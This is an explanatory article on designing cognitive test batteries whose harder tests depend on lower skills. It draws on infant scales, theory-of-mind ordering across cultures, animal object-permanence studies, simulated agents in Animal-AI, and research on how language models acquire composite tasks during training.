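# Testing combined cognitive abilities: batteries in which higher-level tests depend on lower-level skills

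## What it means for one test to depend on another

A cognitive test battery is a set of tests that a researcher gives to one subject, such as a child, an animal or a computer program, to find out what it can do. In some batteries, a subject can pass the harder tests only if it has the abilities that the easier ones measure and can use several of them together. Psychologists first built such batteries for infants. Researchers have since used them on game-playing bots, simulated agents that face tests borrowed from animal research, and multimodal AI models, which take images or video as well as text.

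Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe a task that shows how much one test can contain. A simulated agent starts in a walled arena and sees a piece of food, in this world a green ball, drop out of sight behind one of three walls. To get the food it must cross a ramp and go round the wall. That takes at least four things:

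- Sight: the agent has to pick out the food, and tell walls and ramps from floor.
- Movement: it has to steer over the ramp and round the wall before time runs out.
- Memory: it has to retain, all the way there, which of the three walls hides the food.
- Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. An agent without it has no reason to look behind a wall at all.

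The researchers wanted to measure object permanence. The test also requires the other skills because the agent can't show that it knows where the food is without them.

If the agent fails, any of the four may be at fault, and the score is the same in each case. Burden and colleagues give the example of an agent that understands that the food is still there but steers badly, takes a roundabout route and runs out of time. A pass is no easier to interpret. An agent that picks a wall at random gets the right one a third of the time, and an agent whose training rewarded it for going forward a few steps and turning left will find the food whenever the food is on the left.

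The same problem arises outside simulations. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) describes a run in which the multimodal model GPT-5.1 steered a robot towards a toy penguin. When the toy left the camera's view, the model correctly inferred that it was now to the robot's left. When the toy left the view again, the model again reasoned that it was close by on the left, but then mistook a different penguin, far off near a red cabinet, for the original one. The distant penguin had already been in the previous frame, so a model that remembered that frame could have ruled it out. One run is not enough to tell whether the model's memory failed or whether it never picked out the distant penguin in the earlier frame, which would be a failure of sight.

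### Abilities, skills and tests

Ability is what a subject can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists and psychologists often call ability "competence", after a distinction Noam Chomsky made famous in the study of language. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an extreme example in which a person who can read is unable to read a page because an obstacle is in front of it.

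Harding and Sharadin have proposed a more exact definition of a capability for machine learning. As *Just aware enough* (2026) reports it, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Because success must be reliable, a lucky pass is not enough, and because the conditions must be appropriate, a failure caused by the set-up does not count against the model. It is not obvious, though, what counts as trying in a program.

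A test's target ability is the one its designer means to measure. A prerequisite skill is a simpler ability that the test also requires. The term comes from child psychology, where *Prerequisite skills in cognitive testing* introduced it because IQ tests rely on skills that change rapidly in early childhood. Whether a skill counts as a prerequisite depends on the test. Memory is a prerequisite skill in the food task, but it is nearly all that the radial maze is meant to measure. In this maze, food lies out of sight at the end of each arm, and the animal has to remember which arms it has already visited. The maze is a standard apparatus in animal research, and Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020) recreated it in simulation in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*.

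A composite test requires a subject to use several skills together on one task. This ability is called integration, and a subject can lack it despite having each skill separately. For example, an agent might remember the right wall while standing still and cross ramps well while it can see the food, but forget the wall while crossing a ramp.

Most tests in AI are composite. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 61.2% defined what they measured as a composite, while 36.5% treated it as a single whole. One benchmark's definition of "agentic capabilities", for example, included recognizing a user's intent and producing output in a fixed structure.

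### False passes and false failures

A subject gets a false pass when it passes a test without the target ability, by using another skill or a cue, or by chance. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, found many false passes in an established benchmark, the Perception Test. Some of its videos show the shell game, in which someone hides an object under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the viewer has to say where the object is. The obvious target ability is tracking an object by its motion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best models at the time, scored 80%. But in some clips the cups looked different from one another or were transparent, so a single frame was enough to find the object, and in others nobody moved the cups. When Liu and Lee kept only the 65 clips with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31%, slightly below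 the 33% expected from guessing.

A false pass can occur even when the pictures have no flaw. Burden and colleagues invented simulated agents, which they call fraudsters, whose only rule is to go to where they last saw the food. In the food task, this rule and object permanence lead to the same wall. They lead to different places in a test modelled on experiments with chicks. In that test, the food rolls away, the lights go out, and the food turns in the dark and stops behind a barrier, so an agent following the rule goes into lava.

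A false failure occurs when a subject has the target ability but fails a test because it lacks something else the test demands. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about how many of young children's failures are of this sort. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied the question in AI by comparing more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. They predicted that extra demands would hurt weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones, and their results supported this prediction. A needlessly demanding test therefore exaggerates the difference in ability between weak and strong subjects.

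It can be hard to tell whether a failure is a false failure of the ability being tested. Liu and Lee showed Gemini 3 Pro videos in which the cups never moved and asked where the ball was at the end. The model often named the right cup at first, then described swaps that had not happened and answered wrongly. When asked instead where the ball was at the start, it was nearly always right. So the model had seen where the ball went, and the invented swaps caused its wrong answers. But its right answers do not prove that it had object permanence, because a model can answer the reworded question from the opening frames alone.

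### Conjunctive and compensatory tasks

In a conjunctive task, every skill is needed. Reading a story aloud takes eyesight, speech and knowledge of the alphabet, so someone who does not know the letters cannot do it, however good their voice is. In a compensatory task, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. For example, a person may find their way across an unfamiliar town by reading a map well despite having no sense of direction, or the reverse.

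Burden and colleagues express the difference as one between multiplying and adding. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chances that an agent copes with the demands on its sight, movement, memory and object permanence. If the food task is conjunctive, and lapses in one skill are independent of lapses in another, the chance of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

In a compensatory task the terms are added instead, for example in an average. Take an agent with perfect sight, movement and memory that copes with hidden objects one time in ten. Multiplying the terms gives 0.1, while averaging them gives about 0.78 because the three strong abilities make up for the weak one. Multiplication also makes composite tests harder than their parts. An agent that meets each of the four demands nine times in ten will pass only 66% of the time.

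The kind of task depends on details of the set-up. If the agent could look behind all three walls in turn, patient searching would make up for a poor memory, and even for a lack of object permanence. Burden and colleagues prevent this in their tests of this type by using ramps that the agent cannot cross back over, so an agent that crosses the wrong one fails.

### Three claims about dependence

The practice of putting tests in order comes from the study of children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described mental development as a single course through a fixed sequence of stages, and later psychologists built ordered scales for testing infants. This history has left the word "depends" ambiguous. Someone who holds that walking depends on crawling, or that finding hidden food depends on object permanence, may have any of these claims in mind:

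- Requirement: no subject can do the task without using the skill.
- Order of acquisition: children, or members of some species, acquire the skill before they can do the task.
- Reliance: this particular system uses the skill when it does the task.

Most children crawl before they walk, but walking does not require crawling. In the *WHO Motor Development Study*, which followed 816 children in five countries, about 90% reached five of the six milestones in a common order, but 4.3% never crawled on hands and knees. *Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) adds that infants in some cultures skip crawling or start it after they can walk, although the early researcher Arnold Gesell considered it an essential step and some therapists still believed that infants must learn to crawl first. People often assume that an earlier skill is a necessary one. Lancaster University's *Antecedent-consequent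 relationships* distinguishes a weak sense of "precursor", something that merely comes first, from a strong sense, something without which the later event would not occur. It notes that in most cases researchers have inferred the strong sense from similarities of form and timing.

Two subjects can pass the same test by relying on different skills. In a shell game with a red, a blue and a green cup, a person may well rely on tracking, following the right cup by eye throughout, although remembering its colour would be enough. Gemini 3 Pro also passed on clips of this sort, but its performance collapsed when the cups were identical, which suggests that it had not relied on tracking.

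Requirement is by far the strongest of these claims. If a task requires a skill, no child can do the task before acquiring the skill, and every system that succeeds relies on the skill. Neither consequence alone implies requirement. Requirement is also the hardest claim to defend, because it covers every possible subject and one counterexample refutes it. Some vision researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary.

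Some requirements also apply to one kind of system and not another. Liu and Lee prove that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed depth (the type of neural network behind these models) cannot in general track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos unless it works through intermediate steps. People follow the cups in a shell game with little conscious effort. The proof does not cover games with three cups, but in experiments on those games, training on answers alone failed, while a model that learned to write out the object's path before answering got more than 90% right. An order of skills that holds for children is therefore only a hypothesis about an artificial system, and a tester has to check it on that system.

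### What a tester can take for granted

Crosby and colleagues list the basic functions that animal experiments take for granted: the subject can move, it recognises the relevant features of its surroundings, and it wants the reward, which is almost always food. For example, a researcher who hides a treat under one of three cups does not first check that the ape can see the cups, can lift one and wants the treat. The assumption is reasonable because an animal that lacked any of these functions would be unlikely to have survived long enough to take part.

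Artificial agents have no such past. In Animal-AI, the simulated arena used for the food task, an agent receives an image as an array of pixels and can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right. Its design and training determine whether it distinguishes a green ball from the floor and, if so, whether it moves towards the ball. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) therefore gives plain food retrieval its own category, because later tests make sense only for agents that share the animals' motivation. An agent that never learned to seek food will fail every test in which food is the reward, whatever its other abilities.

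The assumption can fail badly, as it did for many of the agents that teams entered in a competition held in this arena. Burden and colleagues analysed 68 of these agents on 69 tasks that required little more than seeing a piece of food and going to it. The best agents passed 99% of the tasks, the worst passed 4%, and 28 of the 68 passed fewer than half. If one of those 28 failed to find food behind a wall, the result would provide almost no evidence about object permanence. For this reason, the object-permanence battery that Burden and colleagues used includes 521 tests of basic skills alone, such as going to visible food, using ramps and keeping out of lava.

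The basic skills in doubt are different for language models. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required answers in a specific format, which can be a challenge in itself, and complicated instructions can lower scores, especially for weaker models.

Animals and artificial agents also differ in their prior experience of a test. Crosby and colleagues point out that researchers often record only an animal's first experience of a new apparatus. Many AI tests, by contrast, let the agent train on the same task or slight variations of it, so the agent may learn to solve the task without the ability being tested. But a tester can reset an artificial agent and run it again as often as necessary. Burden and colleagues used 2,188 different tests in their study of object permanence, far more than anyone could give an ape.

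## Working out which skills depend on which

Before writing any tests, the designer of a battery needs to work out which skills require which others. A mistake here affects every later step. For example, if the designer wrongly believes that crossing ramps requires object permanence, and an agent crosses ramps but cannot find hidden food, the designer will blame faulty measurement, even though an agent could cross ramps without having object permanence.

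There are three ways to get an order:

- Analyse the task: work out what a subject has to do from start to finish, and which skills each step takes.
- Observe the order of acquisition: test many subjects, or the same subjects as they develop, and see which skills come first.
- Build the tasks out of known parts, so that the order follows from the construction.

Observation alone cannot show that one skill depends on another, because a skill that develops earlier may not be necessary for the later one. Analysis and construction are meant to identify dependence directly, but both can lead to errors that only observation reveals. A tester will usually need more than one of these methods.

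### Analysing the task

The analyst goes through the task from the first thing the subject perceives to the response that the tester scores, and asks of each skill whether any subject could succeed without it. In the food task, an agent can succeed without memory if it turns towards the right wall when the food drops and keeps that wall in the middle of its view all the way. Memory is a prerequisite only if the route forces the agent to look away. An analyst who considered only "hidden food tasks" in general would miss this.

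The method is weak because it relies on the analyst's imagination, and people tend to think of how a person would do the task. The vision researchers who expected certain tasks to need feedback connections may have made this mistake. Some designers borrow an order instead of deriving one. For example, the levels of ConsScale, a scale for rating artificial agents, are based on ideas about biological evolution and development.

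### Guttman scales

If a harder task requires the skills behind an easier one, every subject who passes the harder task should also pass the easier one, apart from slips and lucky guesses. The sociologist Louis Guttman formalized this idea in the 1940s. In a perfect Guttman scale, every subject who passes an item also passes all the easier items, so the number of passes is enough to tell which items the subject passed. In an ordinary exam, two students who each score 50% may have got entirely different questions right.

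Real data are almost never perfect. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is the share of individual results that someone could reconstruct correctly from the subjects' total scores:

CR = 1 − (number of errors) ÷ (number of subjects × number of items)

The table gives invented results for six agents on four tests in an arena like Animal-AI. In the hidden-food test, the food is behind a single wall on a flat floor. The food task adds ramps and a choice of three walls.

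| Agent | Visible food | Ramp | Hidden food | Food task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the columns are in order of difficulty, only agent D does not fit. With a total of 2, it should have passed the visible-food and ramp tests and failed the others, but it failed the ramp test and passed the hidden-food test. That makes two errors in 24 results, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/24 = 0.92. By convention, researchers treat a set of items as a scale if the coefficient is at least 0.90.

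That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, partly because errors can be counted in more than one way. A more lenient method counts the fewest changes that would make a row fit. Agent D's row needs only one change, so the coefficient rises to 0.96.

A more serious problem is that the coefficient depends on how many subjects pass each item. Someone who ignored the totals and guessed the majority result on each test would be right in 16 of the 24 cases in the table, or 67%. Such guesses are right more often when pass rates are more extreme. If four unrelated tests had pass rates of 95%, 90%, 10% and 5%, guessing the majority result would be right 92.5% of the time. By the lenient count, the coefficient could not be lower than that, so the four tests would qualify as a scale despite being unrelated. For this reason, many researchers also report an index of consistency that Bert Green proposed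 in 1956. It is 0 if the items fit no better than unrelated items with the same pass rates would, and 1 if they form a perfect scale.

### Ordered scales for infants and young children

Užgiris and Hunt (1975), in *Assessment in infancy*, turned Piaget's account of the first two years of life into seven ordinal scales, which put steps in order without implying that they are equally far apart. The scales cover skills such as imitating sounds, imitating gestures and understanding cause and effect. One scale tests how infants follow and find objects. At first the infant follows a moving object with its eyes. Later it retrieves a toy that a cloth partly covers, then one that the cloth covers completely, then one under one of several cloths. In the hardest steps, the examiner puts the toy in a box, moves the box under a cloth and brings it out empty, so the infant has to work out where the toy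 went.

Užgiris and Hunt tested 84 infants aged between one month and two years. Green's index was very high, ranging from 0.80 to 0.99 across the scales, but this is partly due to the wide range of ages. Older infants can do more of everything, so in such a sample almost any two milestones that usually come at different ages will form a scale, as first tooth and first word probably would. Within the object scale, the content of the steps makes dependence plausible, since it is hard to see how an infant could work out where a toy went inside a box without understanding that a covered toy still exists. Užgiris and Hunt kept the scales separate because they did not claim a single order for all the abilities they tested.

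The second example has a narrower range of ages and a much less obvious order. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people want, know, believe and feel. In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu gave seven theory-of-mind tasks to 75 children aged from just under three to six and a half. Five of the tasks formed a scale, from easiest to hardest:

1. Diverse desires: two people can want different things. The child says which of two snacks they prefer, hears that a toy man prefers the other, and predicts which one he will choose.
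2. Diverse beliefs: two people can believe different things about the same situation, even when the child does not know who is right.
3. Knowledge access: someone who has never looked inside a box does not know what is in it.
4. False belief: someone who has seen only the outside of a plaster box will think that it contains plasters, although the child knows that there is a toy pig inside.
5. Hidden emotion: someone can feel sad and look happy.

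Pass rates fell from 95% on the first task to 32% on the last. Sixty of the 75 children fitted the order exactly, and the coefficient of reproducibility was 0.96. Guessing the majority result on each task would have given about 0.76, so the order is informative about individual children.

*Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben*, a German replication with 107 children aged three to five, confirmed the order. However, the children did better, and their results fitted the scale better, when they got the tasks in order of increasing difficulty than when they got them in an arbitrary order. Always starting with the easy items may therefore produce part of the pattern that the scale is meant to measure.

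### The same skills in a different order

Some children elsewhere follow a different order from Wellman and Liu's. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compares 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and reports a largely common sequence with some cultural differences. *Development and use of theory of mind in social and cultural context* (Selcuk, Gonultas and Ekerim-Akbulut, 2023) reviews this and later work and distinguishes two main orders. Children in the United States and Australia typically grasp diverse beliefs before knowledge access, while children in China and Iran typically grasp these two in the reverse order. The other three steps have the same positions in both orders.

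Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011) tested 77 Australian and 58 Iranian children aged three to six. The two groups differed in the order of the steps but not in their overall mastery of the scale. The order also varies among children in the same country. Selcuk and colleagues report that 62% of Turkish children in one study showed the order typical of China and Iran, compared with 75–85% of Chinese and Iranian children.

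Researchers have usually explained the difference by culture, suggesting that families that value harmony may expose children to fewer disagreements and put more weight on acquiring knowledge. The evidence is mixed. Taumoepeau (2025), in *Pragmatics and Theory of Mind across cultures*, notes that the few studies that measured parents' collectivism or individualism directly found no apparent relation to the order of the steps, although such measures may be too crude to capture how parents talk to their children. In Turkey, children in crowded households with several adults did better on diverse beliefs than children in nuclear families, even though Selcuk and colleagues describe crowded households as common in collectivist societies.

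For a tester, the reversal matters more than its cause because it shows that neither skill requires the other, provided that the translated tasks measure the same things. Many American and Australian children understand diverse beliefs but not knowledge access, and many Chinese and Iranian children apparently show the reverse. A tester with only the American data would have had a coefficient of 0.96 supporting a chain that wrongly makes knowledge access depend on understanding diverse beliefs.

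### Branching orders

A single chain cannot represent two skills that do not depend on each other. In the table of agents, C can cross ramps but cannot find hidden food, and D does the reverse. Swapping the ramp and hidden-food columns only means that C, rather than D, does not fit the chain. A partial order, which allows branches, fits both agents. The ramp test and the hidden-food test each require going to visible food but do not require each other, and the food task requires all three skills.

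The mathematical psychologists Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed a general theory of such arrangements, known as knowledge spaces, from the 1980s onwards. They call the set of tasks that a subject can do its knowledge state. An order is useful because it rules out most of the states that would otherwise be possible. If four tasks are independent, a subject may be able to do any combination of them, which gives 2⁴ = 16 states. In a chain of four there are only five, because the subject can do none of the tasks, the easiest one, the easiest two, the easiest three or all of them. The branching order for the agents allows six:

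- nothing
- visible food
- visible food and ramp
- visible food and hidden food
- visible food, ramp and hidden food
- all four tests

Each agent in the table is in a different one of these states, so there are no errors left.

The number of states that ordering rules out grows quickly with the number of tasks. Wellman and Liu's five tasks allow 32 states if they are independent and six if they form a chain. For ten tasks, the figures are 1,024 and 11. Leaving diverse beliefs and knowledge access unordered adds only one state to the five-task chain, so accommodating both groups of children takes seven states instead of six.

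But removing links from an order never makes it fit the data worse, and an order with no links fits any data. A designer who adds a branch after seeing the results, as in this example, should therefore test the new order on other subjects.

A partial order also assumes that every prerequisite is necessary. Knowledge spaces can represent compensatory tasks too, where one skill can make up for the lack of another. For example, someone who can cross an unfamiliar town must be able to read a map or have a sense of direction, but doesn't need both. This rules out only one of the eight possible combinations of the three abilities, which is being able to cross the town with neither of the other two. No partial order allows exactly the remaining seven, because a partial order cannot express "or".

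In 2004 Jacqueline Leighton, Mark Gierl and Stephen Hunka proposed the attribute hierarchy method, which orders skills, which they call attributes, rather than tasks. The designer draws up the hierarchy before writing any items, then works out which combinations of skills an item could require. If steering and remembering a place each require sight, and searching for something out of sight requires all three, then the hierarchy allows only five of the 15 possible combinations of these four skills. The designer need not try to write items for the other ten, such as a test that requires searching but not sight.

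The designer then lists the right and wrong answers that each possible skill profile should produce, and compares subjects' answers with the list. If a subject's answers match no profile, the subject may have slipped or guessed. If many subjects give the same unexpected pattern of answers, the hierarchy is probably wrong.

### A check on language models

Researchers can't control the years of experience that give children their skills. With language models, they can build a task out of simpler ones and then examine versions of the model saved during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* to test whether models acquire skills in a stable order, learning the parts of a task no later than the whole, even though nobody arranges the training text to teach skills in sequence. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

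They wrote 53 simple tasks and made 38 composite tasks by chaining simple operations. Turning "run" into "RUNNING", for example, takes the "-ing" form and capital letters, and turning "hola" into "olleh" takes translation from Spanish and reversal. They ran the tasks on saved versions of open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned at the first saved version whose accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold. If t(part) and t(composite) are these times, the hypothesis is that

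t(part) ≤ t(composite)

for every part of every composite. Liu and colleagues are careful to say that the dependence lies in the design of the tasks, and that a model need not compute the composite by way of its parts.

Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple operations on strings of letters, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The average fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead defined a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

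The test of dependence gave a weaker result. In 54 of 76 cases, or 71%, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. A composite that requires its parts should never emerge before them, so in the remaining 29% of cases either the dependence was not real or the tests did not measure it properly.

In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the accuracy curves that Liu and colleagues had released for four models. The main analysis covers nine simple tasks, 20 composites and 46 links between a composite and one of its parts. The part emerged no later than the composite in 63–69% of comparisons, depending on the threshold. With ties left out, the part came first in only 25–28%, so the composite usually came first.

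These figures imply that about half the comparisons were ties, which is unsurprising because a part and a composite can both cross the threshold between one saved version and the next. The result also depends on how one measures timing. Wang tried ranking tasks by the area under the accuracy curve, which favours tasks on which the model did well for more of its training and produces few ties. The part came first in 62% of comparisons by this measure, but in only 25% when tasks were ranked by the moment of steepest improvement.

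The inversions are weak evidence that models often learn composites without their parts. Wang found that they were concentrated in tasks that ask for part of a word or text, where the simple task was stricter than the composite about the format of the answer. At one point in its training, a version of the open model OLMo 2 scored 81% on a task that combines taking the first letter with capitalising, but 7% on taking the first letter alone. The low score almost certainly understates the model's skill. All three cases in which Liu and colleagues saw a composite emerge before both its parts involve the same first-letter task. In their examples, the simple task presents a whole sentence and the composites present a single word, so the simple task has a difficulty that the composites lack.

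Wang found that in six of the 20 composite tasks, one of the operations makes no difference to any answer. For example, reversing a word has no effect if every word in the task is a single letter, and neither does putting a French translation into lower case if the translations are already in lower case. These six tasks account for 14 of the 46 links. Building a task out of known parts therefore does not guarantee that a subject needs all of them. The builder has to delete each operation in turn and check that the correct answers change.

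### Why a shared order does not prove dependence

Even a perfectly consistent order would not explain why the skills come in that order. Using the area measure, Wang checked how often pairs of models agreed on which of two tasks came first. They agreed 91% of the time for a composite and one of its own parts, 86% for a composite and a simple task that was not one of its parts, and 78% for two unrelated simple tasks. When Wang compared parts with non-parts for each composite separately, the average difference in agreement was only 3 percentage points and was not clearly different from zero. Most of the agreement seems to come from composites being harder than simple tasks, whatever they consist of, rather than from dependence on particular parts.

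Correlations have the same weakness. Larger models with more training tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on two unrelated skills rise together, including in multimodal models. Researchers can rule out some common causes but rarely all of them. *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind* (Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues, 2026) followed children from age four to seven and a half. Theory of mind at four predicted more advanced theory of mind at seven and a half, even after the researchers controlled for general cognitive ability. This makes it more likely that the early skill contributes to the later one. But a child whose family talks a lot about thoughts and feelings might do well at both ages without either skill depending on the other. The study also identified four paths of development, including one for children who performed inconsistently, so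 a single order would not have described all the children.

Better evidence comes from changing one skill and observing the effect on another. Liu and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2023) drew a link from skill A to skill B if training a model on A reduced the amount of data it needed to learn B. Such a link shows that A helps with B, but not that B requires A, since a model might also learn B from more data alone. To support the claim that B requires A, a tester has to look for subjects that lack A and see whether any of them can do B. If none can, the claim is more credible, especially if the subjects differ widely in design and training.

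## Writing the tests and their controls

With an order of skills in hand, the designer can write a test for each step in it. A test of a higher ability should meet two conditions:

- A subject that lacks one of the lower skills cannot pass it.
- A subject that has all the lower skills, but not the target ability, cannot pass it either.

A higher-level test does not combine the intended skills if a subject can pass it without one of the lower skills, and it only measures the lower skills again if they are enough for a pass. Because a subject can pass any test by luck, in practice a subject counts as unable to pass if it passes no more often than a guesser would.

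The most direct way to check whether a test requires an ability is to give it to subjects that certainly lack that ability. To find out whether a test requires sight, for example, a tester can feed the agent a black image and see whether it still finds the food. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a similar check to find out whether lower skills alone were enough to pass. They wrote a simple program that goes towards food it can see, keeps away from lava and steers round walls, but remembers nothing. It passed 98.5% of the basic tasks in their simulated arena. When the food was out of sight, it passed 4% of the tests in which the food had fallen into a hole in the floor and 11% of those in which the food was behind one of three walls. But it passed 49% of the tests modelled on experiments with chicks, so lower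 skills alone were often enough for those, probably because the food is on one of only two sides and an agent that wanders round walls will often run into it.

Both conditions guard only against false passes. A test could meet them and still be useless because its time limit is too short for anyone to pass.

### Listing the demands and the other routes

The conditions suggest a procedure:

1. List everything that the subject has to perceive, know, remember, want and do between the start of the test and the response that counts.
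2. List every other way of producing that response, including ways that no person would think of using.
3. Change the test to remove each unwanted demand and block each unwanted route. Where that is impossible, measure the demand or the route with a separate test.

The food task is based on a test for apes, in which an experimenter hides food under one of three identical cups and the ape may lift only one. The ape has to watch the food being hidden, understand that it still exists, remember which cup it is under, want the food, and lift the cup. It could also succeed by smelling the food, by noticing where the experimenter is looking, by always choosing the left cup, if the food happens to be there, or by guessing.

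Some of these routes are easy to block. Rubbing food on all three cups makes smell useless, and ending the trial after one choice prevents trial and error. But no change to the cups can reveal that a subject is simply going to where it last saw the food, so detecting this requires a different test.

### Cues that give the answer away

Research on how animals track hidden objects shows how much difference the second list can make. In the hardest standard test, called invisible displacement, the experimenter puts an object in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the object there and then shows that the container is empty. The animal never sees the object leave the container, so it has to work out where that happened. *Tracking the displacement of objects* (Barth and Call, 2006) describes a related test in which the object stays under an opaque cup and the experimenter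 moves the cup while other cups are present.

Researchers had reported that apes, parrots, members of the crow family and several other kinds of animal succeeded at invisible displacement tests. In 2014 the psychologist Kelly Jaakkola reviewed these studies. She found that in many, people who knew where the object was could have influenced the result, and that many had not ruled out simple learned associations. In some simplified versions of the test, an animal could have succeeded because of where its attention happened to be, without understanding the hidden movement. Jaakkola concluded that good evidence remained only for great apes.

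Work on dogs shows what a learned association can look like. In 2004 Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues used a container to hide an object in one of three boxes and varied where the container ended up. The dogs found the object only if the container finished next to the right box. They were apparently following a rule such as "search beside the container", which works whenever the experimenter puts the container down near the hiding place. Children aged 18 and 24 months did equally well wherever the container finished.

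The alternative explanations that a tester has to rule out depend on the species. Irene Pepperberg, who had tested Grey parrots, disputed Jaakkola's conclusion about them. Jaakkola accepted that smell and cues from people might not be a concern with parrots, but still wanted a study that ruled out associative learning.

A simulation can accidentally reveal where the food is, even without smells or an experimenter who glances at the right cup. The food may stick out slightly above the wall, or the designer may have put it behind the wall nearest the start more often than elsewhere. A good general control is to start the test with the food already hidden, so the subject never sees where it went. A subject that still does better than chance must be using an unintended cue, even if the tester doesn't know what it is.

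### Action sequences learned in training

A subject may also pass a test by repeating a learned series of movements. Crosby and colleagues recommend testing the same skill in several set-ups that call for different movements. If the food is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, at varying distances, no fixed sequence will reach it every time.

With an artificial agent, the tester can also control what it practises. Voudouris and colleagues trained agents on five different selections of tasks. Some agents trained only on basic tasks, others also on control tasks with visible food, and others also on 300 of the tests themselves. An agent from one of the first two groups has never practised finding hidden food in these set-ups, so if it passes, it cannot be repeating a solution that it learned there. (It might still be using a habit from the other tasks, such as always going round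 walls.)

Researchers have also controlled the experience of animals from birth. *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, a forum post, summarises experiments on chicks raised in virtual reality. One group spent four days with a single virtual object in an otherwise empty room and never saw one thing hide another. The researchers then tested them with two screens. In the main experiment, chicks saw thousands of events in which objects stopped existing once hidden, and none in which they persisted, but still behaved as if hidden objects persist. They are therefore very unlikely to have learned this behaviour from experience. It could still come from an inborn rule, and psychologists may disagree about whether following such a rule counts as understanding.

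### Simple rules that imitate the ability

Chiandetti and Vallortigara designed their tests on chicks so that the right choice depended on the physical properties of the hiding places. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks* (2011), they raised each newborn chick alone with a small object. The chick imprinted on the object, meaning that it treated the object as a companion and tried to rejoin it. They first got the chicks used to following the object when it disappeared behind either of two identical screens. In the tests, after the object disappeared, the chick faced two different screens, only one of which could be hiding it. The other was too low, too narrow or at the wrong slant. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could hide the object, even if they had never been allowed to touch or peck the object.

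The chicks had practised with identical screens, so practice could not have taught them which screen to choose. But in the tests of height and width, a chick that liked large screens would have made the same choices as one reasoning about the object. A tester can check for this with an object small enough to fit behind both screens. A chick that likes large screens will still choose the larger one, which a chick reasoning about the object would have no reason to prefer.

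In simulation, Voudouris and colleagues dealt with the same problem by combining different types of test. Going to where the food was last seen doesn't work in the chick tests that include a blackout. Going behind the largest wall works in many of the chick tests, but doesn't help when there are three walls of equal width, or holes and no walls. An agent following either rule would pass at least one type of test, but not all of them.

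An agent that followed both rules, using the second only after a blackout, would pass most of the tests without object permanence. The tester could add a test that this agent would fail, but someone could then think of a more complicated rule that passes it. A battery can only rule out the explanations its designer thought of. But with each new test, the remaining explanations have to be more elaborate, and an agent is less likely to have learned an elaborate rule unless its training rewarded that rule.

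### Chance

Guessing is impossible to block, but its effect is easy to calculate. A guesser passes a three-choice test a third of the time. The chance that it passes five such tests in a row is

(1/3)⁵ = 1/243 ≈ 0.4%.

If the tester allows one mistake in five tests, the chance that a guessing agent passes rises to 11/243, or 4.5%. If 68 agents all guess, the chance that at least one passes all five tests is 1 − (242/243)⁶⁸, or about 24%. A tester who picks the best agent from a large group should therefore test it again before drawing conclusions.

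The calculation assumes that the subject makes a new guess each time, but many artificial agents always respond the same way to the same input. If such an agent passes a test by luck, it will pass all five identical copies, so the chance of five passes is still one in three. The five tests need to differ, and the food should be in each position equally often, so that an agent that always goes left does no better than chance. For language models, pairs of questions with opposite answers serve the same purpose.

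One third is also too high a baseline for an agent that moves at random. Voudouris and colleagues found that several kinds of random agent passed only 6.7% of the tests with three walls, presumably because they seldom reached any of the hiding places in time. An agent that scored 15% would easily beat these random agents but do much worse than an agent that lacked object permanence, crossed ramps well and chose a ramp at random. The better baseline is an agent that has all the lower skills and guesses only where the target ability would be needed.

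### Demands that hide an ability

False failures come from what developmental psychologists call task demands, which are features of a test that make it harder for reasons unrelated to the target ability. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the same sum into a story about apples adds a task demand, because the child now also has to understand the story.

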